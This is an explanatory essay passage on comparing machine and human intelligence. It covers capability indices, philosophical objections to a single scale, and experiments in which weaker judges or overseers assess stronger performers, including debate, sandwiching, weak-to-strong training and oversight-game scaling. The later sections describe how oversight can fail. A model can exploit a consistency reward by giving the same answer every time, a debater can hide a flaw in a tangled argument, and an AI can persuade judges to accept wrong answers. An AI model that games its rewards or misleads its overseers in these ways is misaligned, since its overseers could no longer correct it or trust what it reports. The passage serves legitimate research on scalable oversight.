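The index therefore measures a model's general tendency to score well on the benchmarks that Epoch AI includes. Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence, even if no model's answers changed. The index does not account for speed or price. Developers can also optimise models for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates some models as a result.

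In practice, the scale is open-ended only if people keep adding harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. If every benchmark in the set were saturated, the formula would still allow any value of C, but the data could no longer determine which was right.

### Scales of task demand

Hernández-Orallo and his collaborators describe what each question requires instead of inferring a single difficulty from test-takers' results. Their system, ADeLe, has 18 scales for demands such as quantitative reasoning, attention and knowledge. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale, using written descriptions of the levels, so the ratings don't depend on who takes the test. Checking a long but simple form might need a high level of attention and very little reasoning.

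A level 3 in attention and a level 3 in knowledge may not be equally demanding. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the world's population to make the scales comparable. Each level is meant to cut the share of people who succeed by a fixed factor, B. If B is 10, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3.

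Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers used language models to estimate how one would perform. They gave a model a question, a group's success rate and a description of the group, and asked it to predict the rate for a wider population. To check the method, they had models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. The predictions were wrong by an average of only 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. The adjustment seems to have made the TIMSS estimates worse, which raises doubts about using the method for people who resemble neither sample.

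The fitted values of B differed widely. For volume, the amount of material in a task, B was about 32, so only about one person in 33,000 would succeed at level 3. For knowledge, B was about 5, so about one person in 130 would succeed at that level. For comprehension, it was close to 1, so questions rated as harder were hardly any harder for people. For understanding other minds, higher-rated questions appeared easier, probably because there were too few of them. Someone who read a system's levels without this correction could badly misjudge where it is furthest ahead of people.

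Romero and colleagues deliberately keep people as a reference, and compare the idea to James Watt's horsepower. Engineers can use a unit based on horses to measure engines far more powerful than any horse. The comparison only partly works, because the power of horses adds up, but there is no obvious way to combine people into a mind one level higher. If B is 10, about one person in the world would succeed at level 9.9. Higher levels could still describe harder tasks, but there would be no human success rate to give them a common unit.

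### How much still depends on people

The Legg–Hutter measure depends least on people. It uses no human scores or list of tasks, and apart from the definition itself, the main choice is the reference machine. However, it gives no usable numbers. Each step towards a practical test reintroduces human decisions about which kind of program to sample, how much credit to give a copied answer, which benchmarks to include or how to describe a level of difficulty. Using a language model as the rater doesn't avoid this, because people wrote the descriptions of difficulty levels and most of the text the model learned from.

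A measure that depends on human choices is not always flawed. Romero and colleagues note that people also settled the length of the metre by agreement. But switching from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer, whereas a different reference machine, scoring weight or set of benchmarks can change which of two systems scores higher. Evaluators can reduce this problem by trying several reasonable choices and trusting only the rankings that hold under all of them. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores about one unit above the original GPT-4 and would probably stay ahead under almost any sensible selection of benchmarks. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 both score 2.51, so even a small change in the selection could put either ahead.

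## Views that deny a single scale or a mind beyond human understanding

Evaluators can be fairly confident that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4. Comparing a machine with a person is harder, and some writers think there is no answer to which is more intelligent, because intelligence is not a single quantity. Others accept that machines may outdo people but deny that any mind could have thoughts that people could not understand. In their view, a superintelligence would only be faster and have more memory than us.

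### Many abilities and no agreed weights

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that if intelligence were a single quantity, there would be a correct way to rank animals as different as a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, but zoologists have no evidence of one and measure different kinds of thinking separately. According to Kelly, a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which people can't do, but it is much worse than people at most other mental tasks. He expects AI systems to have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and describes them as "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not necessarily above us.

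The table shows how such a comparison can fail to produce a winner. Two imaginary minds attempt 100 tasks of each of four kinds, and the table lists how many each mind completes.

| Kind of task | Mind A | Mind B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling long texts | 20 | 95 |
| Proving theorems | 30 | 80 |
| Working in an unfamiliar kitchen | 90 | 25 |
| Judging what other people feel | 80 | 60 |

Both minds have uneven ability profiles, which AI researchers often call jagged. If all four kinds of task count equally, B averages 65 and A averages 55. If kitchen work counts for 40% and the others for 20% each, A scores 62 and B scores 57. A restaurant and a library could reasonably choose different weights and hire different minds. But someone who asks which mind is more intelligent overall has no specific job to fill, and so has no basis for choosing the weights.

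The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a broader range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to sort or weight them. They argue that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible model will always give a very different number. The Legg–Hutter measure has the same difficulty, since its weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

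Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that the abilities belong together. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes complex processing, as engineers found when they tried to program it. Leaving vision out of a definition of intelligence ignores a large part of human thought, but including it groups vision with skills such as solving word puzzles, and they see no evidence that these share one underlying ability.

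Since 1904, psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The same is broadly true of AI models on benchmarks. A single number works better within each group than for people and models together. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel on comparisons between people and machines, but not the stronger claim that a single scale is never useful.

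### Human generality as a standard

Many definitions avoid choosing weights by using people as the example of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) call this circular. People seem able to learn anything because they can learn medicine, plumbing and chess, but that list contains only things people can learn.

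They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is actually any good at chess. He beats other people, but he would lose to the best programs, and writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. We call him good because we compare him with other people, who are mostly bad at chess. The example shows that human performance is a poor guide to how well a task can be done. Minds may still be comparable, since nobody disputes that the programs play better than Carlsen.

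Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the concept of artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at anything they do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. The researchers would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. This removes the need to test every skill, but someone must still decide how much each task counts. If one system learns a language in a day and a craft in a month, and another does the reverse, which is the faster learner depends on how the two tasks are weighted. Among tasks that people cannot do, the proposal covers only useful ones, and the researchers leave open what makes a task useful.

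### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar if it resembles ours and strange if it does not. It can resemble ours in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. An AI system doesn't, and its hardware is unlike any brain, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it the strangest intelligence we have encountered.

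Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, show how a mind can behave like a human one but work differently inside. They usually give the labels a person would give, but researchers can make them badly mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Critics take this as proof that the classifier never learned what the object was.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested a different explanation in 2019. They altered pictures in this way and relabelled each one with the classifier's wrong answer, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone. The training set would look full of errors to a person, yet the new classifier correctly recognised many unaltered pictures. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained real information about cats and dogs that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the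 original mistakes to human optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

They conclude that we can infer little about a system's other abilities from one absurd mistake or from a high score on an IQ test. A mistake can still matter a great deal for a particular use, as KataGo's losses to a strong amateur showed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also take up a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider. People may expect machines to become much like ordinary humans before they become superintelligent. A system whose strengths and weaknesses never resembled a person's would skip that stage, so anyone waiting for it could miss how capable the system had become.

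If these writers are right, there is no general verdict on whether a system is more intelligent than humans. A judge can still reach many specific verdicts, for example that a system proves theorems better than any person but cooks worse than most people, and can check each of them in the usual ways.

### A lead on every ability

The weights stop mattering if one mind is ahead on everything. Suppose that mind C completes 96, 85, 92 and 81 of the tasks in the table. If the four weights are w₁ to w₄, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, C's lead over A is

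76w₁ + 55w₂ + 2w₃ + 1w₄,

which is positive whatever the weights are. C is therefore superior under every weighting, and a judge could recognise this without agreeing with anyone about which abilities matter most. Measuring the lead is another matter, because it could be anything from 1 point to 76.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replies to Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He agrees that intelligence has many aspects and that it is meaningless to ask whether AlphaGo is more intelligent than Google's search engine. But he argues that a machine that exceeded people on all the relevant dimensions would be smarter than a person even by Kelly's standard.

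The longer the list of abilities, the less likely a machine is to beat people at all of them. If it had a 99% chance of beating people at each ability, independently of the others, it would have an 82% chance of leading on all of 20 abilities but only about a 0.004% chance of leading on all of 1,000. Real abilities are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the problem. A machine that leads on nearly every ability is still hard to rank below a person. Suppose it is 30 points ahead on 99 abilities and 50 points behind on one. To rank the person first, a judge would have to give that one ability more than 37.5% of the total weight. Few people would think that weighting reasonable unless the ability were essential to a particular job.

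Kelly doubts that one system will ever be the best at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs, none of them very well. He points out that machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to fold proteins as well as a specialised one.

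They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, a program might see the start of a string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the next digit. Half of the possible strings with that start continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method of guessing is right half the time on average. But most of those strings have no pattern, while the problems people care about usually do. One system could therefore be better than another at all of these problems without contradicting the theorem.

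The trade-off also assumes a fixed amount of resources. If a system had 1,000 times a person's computing resources and divided them equally among 100 abilities, each ability would get ten times the person's total. A specialised machine with the same resources as the system might still beat it at any single task, but a person might not. Trade-offs are therefore a better reason to expect specialised machines to beat general ones than to expect people to stay ahead of both.

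Russell also replies that a machine does not need to outperform people at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's argument, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to an animal that survives only because people allow it to. The example suggests that the weights given to different abilities are not arbitrary when the question is specific. If the question is which species can decide the other's fate, planning and cooperation count for much more than remembering digits.

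It doesn't follow that intelligence alone decides such contests. People owe much of their power over chimpanzees to tools and knowledge passed down by earlier generations, and Kelly stresses that thinking achieves little without experiments and data. Someone judging a system would do better to ask about specific abilities, such as whether it could break into a bank's computers, than to ask whether it is more intelligent than us. Kelly also accepts that he may be wrong and that researchers might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

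### Universal explainers

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected to the claim that human intelligence is specialised, and Elon Musk has supported him. They say the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised simple computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have so little of these that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

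The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, starts from the same idea and concludes that nothing is beyond human understanding in principle. A machine that can only add and multiply cannot run a chess program. Once a machine can also store results and use them to choose its next step, it can run any program, given enough time and memory. A newer computer may be a million times faster, but an older one with enough time and memory could run all the same programs. In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch argues that brains are universal in this way, so their hardware limits only their speed and memory, and people could overcome those limits with the same technology that a superior mind uses.

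The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* opens with a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* in which Deutsch answers him. Deutsch says that if Rees means our brains are too slow or too small, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that some things would remain incomprehensible even with that help, Deutsch says this amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained, which he considers little better than believing in the supernatural. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and guesses that a true AI would be one too.

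According to a related argument, people with tools are closer to an ideal reasoner than to an insect. No one can teach an ant how a computer works, but people invented computers, and they can write down ideas too large to hold in their heads. On this view, the one great step was from minds that can learn a few things to minds that can learn anything, and a superintelligence could not take another like it.

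Whether people are closer to the ideal reasoner than to the ant depends on how we measure the distance. Given unlimited time, people could learn as much as the ideal reasoner and far more than the ant. In a week, though, the ideal reasoner's lead over people might be much larger than people's lead over the ant. The argument therefore depends on a scale for minds, so it has the same problem as the table of four abilities.

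In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel asks whether everyone is a universal explainer. He cites a survey in which between a fifth and a quarter of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replies that, except in cases such as brain damage, the obstacle is the mind's software. He says these people could learn if they wanted to enough, as his own relatives learned new languages when they had to emigrate. Patel objects that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, and that inherited differences explain this more easily. Deutsch suggests that adults may treat such twins alike because of a trait that researchers have not identified, but he has no evidence of what it is.

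He accepts that no experiment could disprove his general view, since it is a philosophical theory. He defends it by arguing that people who call something incomprehensible must explain why it is, and he thinks they never do so convincingly.

Deutsch's argument is least secure where it moves from running a program to understanding something. One reader in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* observes that with endless time and paper he could calculate an enormous number by following rules and have no idea what it meant. Another replies that Deutsch treats being a universal explainer as more than being a universal computer. But then Deutsch needs a separate argument that people can understand everything, because the universality of computers doesn't establish it.

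A person could check any one of the 17 million lines in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but reading them all at one line a minute for eight hours a day would take about 97 years. At the end, the reader might know that every step was valid and still not see why the theorem is true. People can learn a lot from stronger minds when the ideas are compact enough, as chess grandmasters have from the program AlphaZero, but some important ideas may not be compact.

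### Problems closed to human minds

Some philosophers defend the possibility that Deutsch rejects. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, but that doesn't make electrons any less real or natural.

The world may be explicable without being explicable to us. If so, a mind could be beyond human understanding without being supernatural, contrary to Deutsch's charge. Deutsch can reply that if human minds are universal, we can understand any explanation that another mind can. But whether human minds are universal is the point in dispute, so the charge of believing in the supernatural adds nothing to his case.

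Colin McGinn's example of closure is how the brain produces consciousness. We can observe our experiences by looking inward, but not their connection to the brain. When we study the brain, we find cells and signals, and he argues that theories built from such observations will only ever introduce more physical properties, none of which would explain the connection. He is sure that a natural explanation exists and that people will never find it.

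The linguist Noam Chomsky argues more generally that there are limits to what humans can understand. *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* discusses a rat that can learn complicated mazes but could never learn one that requires a right turn at every prime number, because it has no concept of a prime. Every other organism has limits of this kind, and Chomsky asks whether people are supposed to be "some kind of angels". He adds that the traits that give us some abilities also rule out others, as the body that lets us run 100 metres cannot fly. How we decide to lift a finger and how we choose what to say are among the things he suggests may be permanent mysteries.

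The analogy with rats is suggestive but could fail, as a similar inference about computers does. All simple calculators have a limited range, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that a general-purpose computer must have one too. People also overcame their inability to fly by building aeroplanes. Predictions that something will always be beyond human understanding have a mixed record as well. McGinn notes that the philosopher John Locke thought this about the true science of matter, and that Locke now appears to have been wrong.

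Vlerick and Boudry, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish between being unable to reach a true theory and being unable to grasp it psychologically. They argue that McGinn's reasons support only the second. Similarly, nobody can picture four-dimensional spacetime, but physicists can describe it with equations and test their theories by experiment. If the mind–body problem is like this, people might one day have a correct theory of consciousness that never feels like an explanation.

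Closure would not always stop people from recognising a superior mind. A rat that could never learn the prime-number maze might still notice that another animal always reached the food. McGinn points out that a mind can be aware of a problem it could never solve, so people might know what problem a superintelligence was working on. They would fail to recognise its superiority where a solution had no results they could check. For example, if a machine offered an explanation of consciousness that no person could follow and that predicted nothing new, people could not tell it from nonsense.

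### Understanding that comes too late

Even if Deutsch is right, people may not have enough time to understand a superintelligence's ideas. Suppose a superintelligence proposes a plan for a country's electricity grid, and one person would need a thousand years of study to understand why it should work. The government has to decide within a month. Humans could understand the plan in principle, but the officials are no better off than if it were beyond human understanding.

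Sharing the work would only partly help. If the study divided perfectly, 12,000 people could finish it in a month. But if one person had to do just 1% of it in sequence, that part alone would take ten years. Deutsch would answer that people could speed up their own thinking, but the government would need that technology before the deadline.

Universality means that people could eventually correctly judge any mind whose work could be explained to them. That might be enough for historians, or for mathematicians checking a proof that isn't urgent. An official with only a month to decide on a system's plan would have to judge the system by its record on earlier plans, or rely on a faster checker that people had good reason to trust.

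## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger performers

The formal arguments show limits on what a weaker judge can prove, but not how well real judges do. Psychologists have measured this by having people judge other people, and AI researchers have run similar experiments in which people or weaker AI models judge stronger models.

### People grading other people

The best-known experiments are in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), which argues that doing a task well and judging whether someone else has done it well often take the same skills. A person who doesn't know the rules of grammar will break them and will also miss other people's mistakes.

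In one experiment, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test. The lowest-scoring quarter got 9.2 questions right on average and did better than only about 10% of the group, but they guessed that they had done better than about 61%.

Four to six weeks later, 17 students from the lowest quarter and 19 from the highest came back. Each looked through five classmates' tests and estimated how many answers were right. Kruger and Dunning measured how closely each student's estimates followed the true scores using a correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation averaged 0.37 for the weaker students and 0.66 for the stronger ones. The weaker students' estimates were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the stronger students' by about 1.8.

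The students then saw their own tests again and could revise their self-ratings. The strongest students had first guessed that they beat about 70% of the group. After seeing their classmates' answers, they raised this to 80%, closer to the true figure of 89%. The weakest students had also just read several tests better than their own, but their average guess only went from 61% to 65%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Kruger and Dunning recall a joke by the psychologist Richard Nisbett that the sooner you realised his colleague Amos Tversky was smarter than you, the smarter you were.

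A correlation of 0.37 still means that the weaker students' marks contained some information, and combining several judges can extract more of it. If each judge's marks have a correlation of r with the true scores, and the judges make independent errors, the average of k judges' marks has a correlation of

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r²).

With r = 0.37 and k = 5, this gives about 0.67, so five weak students together should mark about as well as one strong student. In practice they would probably do worse, because people tend to share misconceptions about grammar. If all five think that "between you and I" is correct, averaging their marks will not reveal the mistake.

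### How much of the pattern is a statistical artefact

Much of the pattern in the self-ratings may arise even if the best students have no more insight into their performance than the worst. Suppose that nobody has any idea how well they did, and everyone guesses that they beat 65% of the group. The lowest quarter beat 12.5% on average, so they overestimate themselves by 52.5 points. The highest quarter beat 87.5%, so they underestimate themselves by 22.5 points. These results look much like Kruger and Dunning's.

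Kruger and Dunning anticipated a simpler version of this objection, arguing that chance alone would produce equally large errors at the top and bottom, whereas their participants' errors were much larger at the bottom. But the errors in the example are unequal too, because the common guess is above average. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, reproduce the pattern with a model that also accounts for the limits of the scale, since someone who scores near zero can hardly guess too low.

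In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested Kruger and Dunning's explanation more directly. They gave 151 students and graduates 90 two-choice picture puzzles and asked them after each one how confident they were. They measured each person's skill separately, using an earlier set of 48 puzzles, so that one lucky or unlucky score could not create the pattern Kruger and Dunning had found. When people estimated their overall performance, the least skilled again overestimated themselves most. On individual puzzles, however, they were less confident than the most skilled. The analysis attributed their overestimates to their low scores rather than to poor insight.

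The evidence still supported one part of Kruger and Dunning's account, that weaker performers' confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* reports the same combination on a test of knowledge, with low scorers less confident than high scorers but also less able to tell when they were right. As McIntosh and colleagues explain, someone who lacks the information to answer a question usually also lacks the information to know whether their answer is correct.

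These criticisms apply to how people rate themselves. The finding on how well people graded others is more relevant to judging a superior mind, but it rests on only 36 students and one grammar test. If weaker judges are unsure of themselves, as the later studies suggest, that is encouraging, because it gives them a reason to ask for help.

### Grandmasters learning from a stronger machine

Kruger and Dunning's weaker students saw better answers and learned little from them, but they had no teacher and didn't know which answers were better. Strong chess players did improve after studying a machine they knew was better than them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) worked with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity corresponding to ideas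 about how to play. They kept the ideas that were rare in human games and that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero.

Four grandmasters first tried puzzles based on these ideas unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves for the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

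The samples were very small. If the puzzles were split evenly between the phases, a gain of 6 percentage points would be one extra puzzle out of 16, and a gain of 42 would be five out of 12. Apparently no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also selected ideas that a weaker player could learn, so the results don't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could understand.

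In this experiment, an answer was correct if it matched the move AlphaZero chose. The grandmasters therefore became better at agreeing with AlphaZero, which is an improvement only if AlphaZero is right. There is good evidence that it usually is right in chess, because it beats other strong players. People could learn to agree with a machine's foreign policy advice in the same way, but without a similar record of success to show that the advice was good.

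### Sandwiching

A judge may be able to assess work he could not assess alone if he has help, including from the system he is judging. Methods of this kind are called scalable oversight. They are hard to test because researchers can't tell whether a method worked unless someone can tell whether the system's answers are right.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, suggested a way around this in 2021, which became known as sandwiching. The system sits between two groups of people, one less capable than it at some task and one more capable. An experiment on medical questions might go like this:

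1. Researchers choose questions that doctors can answer reliably, an AI model answers fairly well and members of the public mostly get wrong.
2. Members of the public try to find the right answers with the model's help, but without any help from doctors.
3. The researchers compare their final answers with the doctors'.

If the public's answers come close to the doctors', the method may also work when the model is better than any doctor. Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simple version of this experiment in 2022. People answered exam questions, and questions about long stories that they had little time to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI model. They did better with the model than without it, and better than the model alone.

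The experiment depends on doctors, who would not be available in the situation it simulates. A method that helps a member of the public reach a doctor's level might not help a doctor judge something far beyond current medicine.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems, both trained to win, argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides which won. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that telling the truth would be the best strategy.

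The proposal works well when the debaters can narrow a large disagreement to something small. Suppose debater A claims a total for 1,048,576 numbers, and debater B says it is wrong. The judge has no time to add them up. He asks A for the totals of the first and second halves, checks that they add up to A's original claim, and asks B which half is wrong. They then divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can look it up.

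If A's first total was wrong, then in every round at least one of the two half-totals must be wrong, so B can trace the error to a single number. If A was right, every part is right, and B's objection fails at the final look-up. The judge has settled the dispute with 20 additions and one look-up. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes questions whose answers have no known short proof, such as who would win from a given position in some board games.

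Real debaters may not be able to find the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments that are too long and tangled for the honest side to refute, even if it knows the conclusion is false. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is wrong, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake.

Akbir Khan and colleagues published one of the most encouraging tests in 2024. AI models debated questions about short stories, supporting their answers with quotations, before judges who could not read the stories themselves. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

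The judges in this experiment could have understood the text but were not given it, so the results provide little evidence about judges who could not follow the arguments. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in the same year by having weaker models judge stronger ones. Judges were more accurate with debate than when answering directly if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge and debaters saw the same question.

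People also bring their own opinions to a debate. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed claims about Covid-19. The participants judged more accurately after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after a single system advised them.

### Training a stronger system on weaker judgements

Developers use human judgements to train AI systems as well as to assess them, so if people make mistakes, a system might learn to repeat them. An OpenAI team led by Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov tested this in 2023 by using a weak model in place of the human judge:

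1. They trained a weak model to do a task, such as answering yes-or-no questions, and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a much stronger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the stronger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They measured the result by the share of the gap that the stronger model recovered:

(S − W) / (C − W),

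where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the stronger model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and C is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the three are 60%, 75% and 90%, the stronger model has recovered half the gap. If it had copied all its teacher's mistakes, it would have recovered none.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed almost as well as GPT-3.5, provided that the training also reinforced GPT-4's own answers when they differed from the labels. GPT-4 could probably do the tasks already and needed the labels only to identify which task to do. The method worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

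A student model can therefore surpass its teacher, but the researchers needed the correct answers to know that it had. If the weak model had graded GPT-4 against its own labels, it would have counted every correction of those labels as a mistake.

### How success changes as the gap grows

Most of these experiments used judges only somewhat weaker than the performers. In 2025 Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT measured what happens as the difference increases. They had many AI models play four games in which one side oversees the other, and used Elo ratings to describe the models' strength. When the overseer was 400 points weaker than the system it was overseeing, its estimated success rates were

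| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw that the other side planted in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fell further as the gap grew. A player 400 points weaker has an expected score of about 9% in an ordinary contest, so in three of the games the overseer did little better than it would have by competing directly. Debate was much less sensitive to the gap, but the overseer still failed there almost half the time.

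One idea is to add an intermediate judge, so that a person oversees a slightly stronger system, which oversees a stronger one still. This helps only if success rises steeply enough as the gap shrinks, because every step has to work. Under the ordinary Elo formula, a player 200 points weaker succeeds 24% of the time, so two such steps would both succeed only about 6% of the time, which is worse than one step of 400 points. For debate, each of the two steps would have to succeed about 72% of the time to match the single large step.

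The models in these games date from early 2025 or before. The exact rates may not hold for current systems or for human overseers. The ratings for general strength came largely from people voting for the chatbot replies they preferred, so they partly measured how well each model pleased the voters.

### Judges who can only rule out an answer

An expert who doesn't know the right answer may still be sure that a particular answer is wrong. A heart specialist, for example, might not recognise a patient's disease but be confident that it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

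Suppose each question has four possible answers, each from a different branch of medicine, and each branch has one specialist. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the correct answer belongs to that specialist's branch. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the right answer, and if the specialist says no, they have ruled out one of the three wrong options, each with equal probability.

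Now consider only the questions where the specialist said no. Whenever the system is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong options, so it has a one in three chance of having chosen the one that the specialist ruled out. If the system's answer matches the ruled-out option on 10% of these questions, it must be wrong on about 30% of them. Its estimated accuracy is therefore 70%. The general formula is

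accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2),

where K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option. Here K is 4 and q is 0.9, so the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the right answer, so the researchers need more questions. To match the precision of n full answers, they need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) questions with one option ruled out, where K is the number of options and A is the system's true accuracy. At 70% accuracy with four options, 386 such questions give the same precision as 100 full answers. With ten options, the number rises to about 1,243.

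Mistakes by the specialists also have a larger effect on the estimate. Suppose a system is always right, but the specialists wrongly rule out the correct answer on 5% of the questions. The system will choose the ruled-out option 5% of the time, and its estimated accuracy will be 85%. A system that knew more than the specialists would lose three percentage points of estimated accuracy for every 1% of questions on which it was right and they were wrong.

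The method works for questions that no single expert could answer, but the specialists as a group still know the answers. If each can reliably accept or reject one option, asking all four would settle every question, just as the panel of judges who each hear different musical tones can together separate all of them. Someone also has to list the options, including the right one, which would be impossible if nobody had thought of it.

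### Contradictions as evidence of error

A judge can sometimes find a mistake without an expert's help by asking related questions and looking for contradictions. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 40% chance that it will not. The two forecasts should add up to 100%, not 110%. Even a judge who knows nothing about politics can conclude that at least one of them is wrong by 5 percentage points or more.

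Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used this method in 2023 to look for errors in systems whose answers people could not easily check. A superhuman chess program evaluated positions in opposite ways even though they were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI model acting as a judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's history.

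These checks are useful because they still work when the system is far more capable than the judge. The chess program plays better than any person, yet a beginner who knows that two positions are equivalent can see that its verdicts conflict. A contradiction shows that at least one verdict is wrong, but the absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence that the verdicts are right. If every clock in a house is ten minutes fast, the clocks all agree and still time an egg correctly, and only comparing them with a clock elsewhere would reveal the error.

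Agreement between a system's own answers has the same weakness. If a system answers a question five times, with a 70% chance of being right each time and independent errors, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if it has a false belief about the subject, it may give the same wrong answer all five times. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes training methods that reward a model when its answers agree, and warns that such rewards are vulnerable to shared errors and to exploitation by the model. For example, a model could earn the reward by answering "7" to every question.

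A judge can learn more from agreement by choosing questions whose answers have to fit something outside the system. A false theory of how a disease spreads may be internally consistent but still predict the wrong number of hospital patients next month.

### What a judge's approval is worth

In many of these methods, someone ultimately decides whether an argument is convincing, so a system that is very good at persuading people could win approval for wrong answers as well as right ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

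In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for the statement, and rated it again. A comparison group talked to an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader changed people's ratings than the unrelated conversation did.

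| Persuader | Points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
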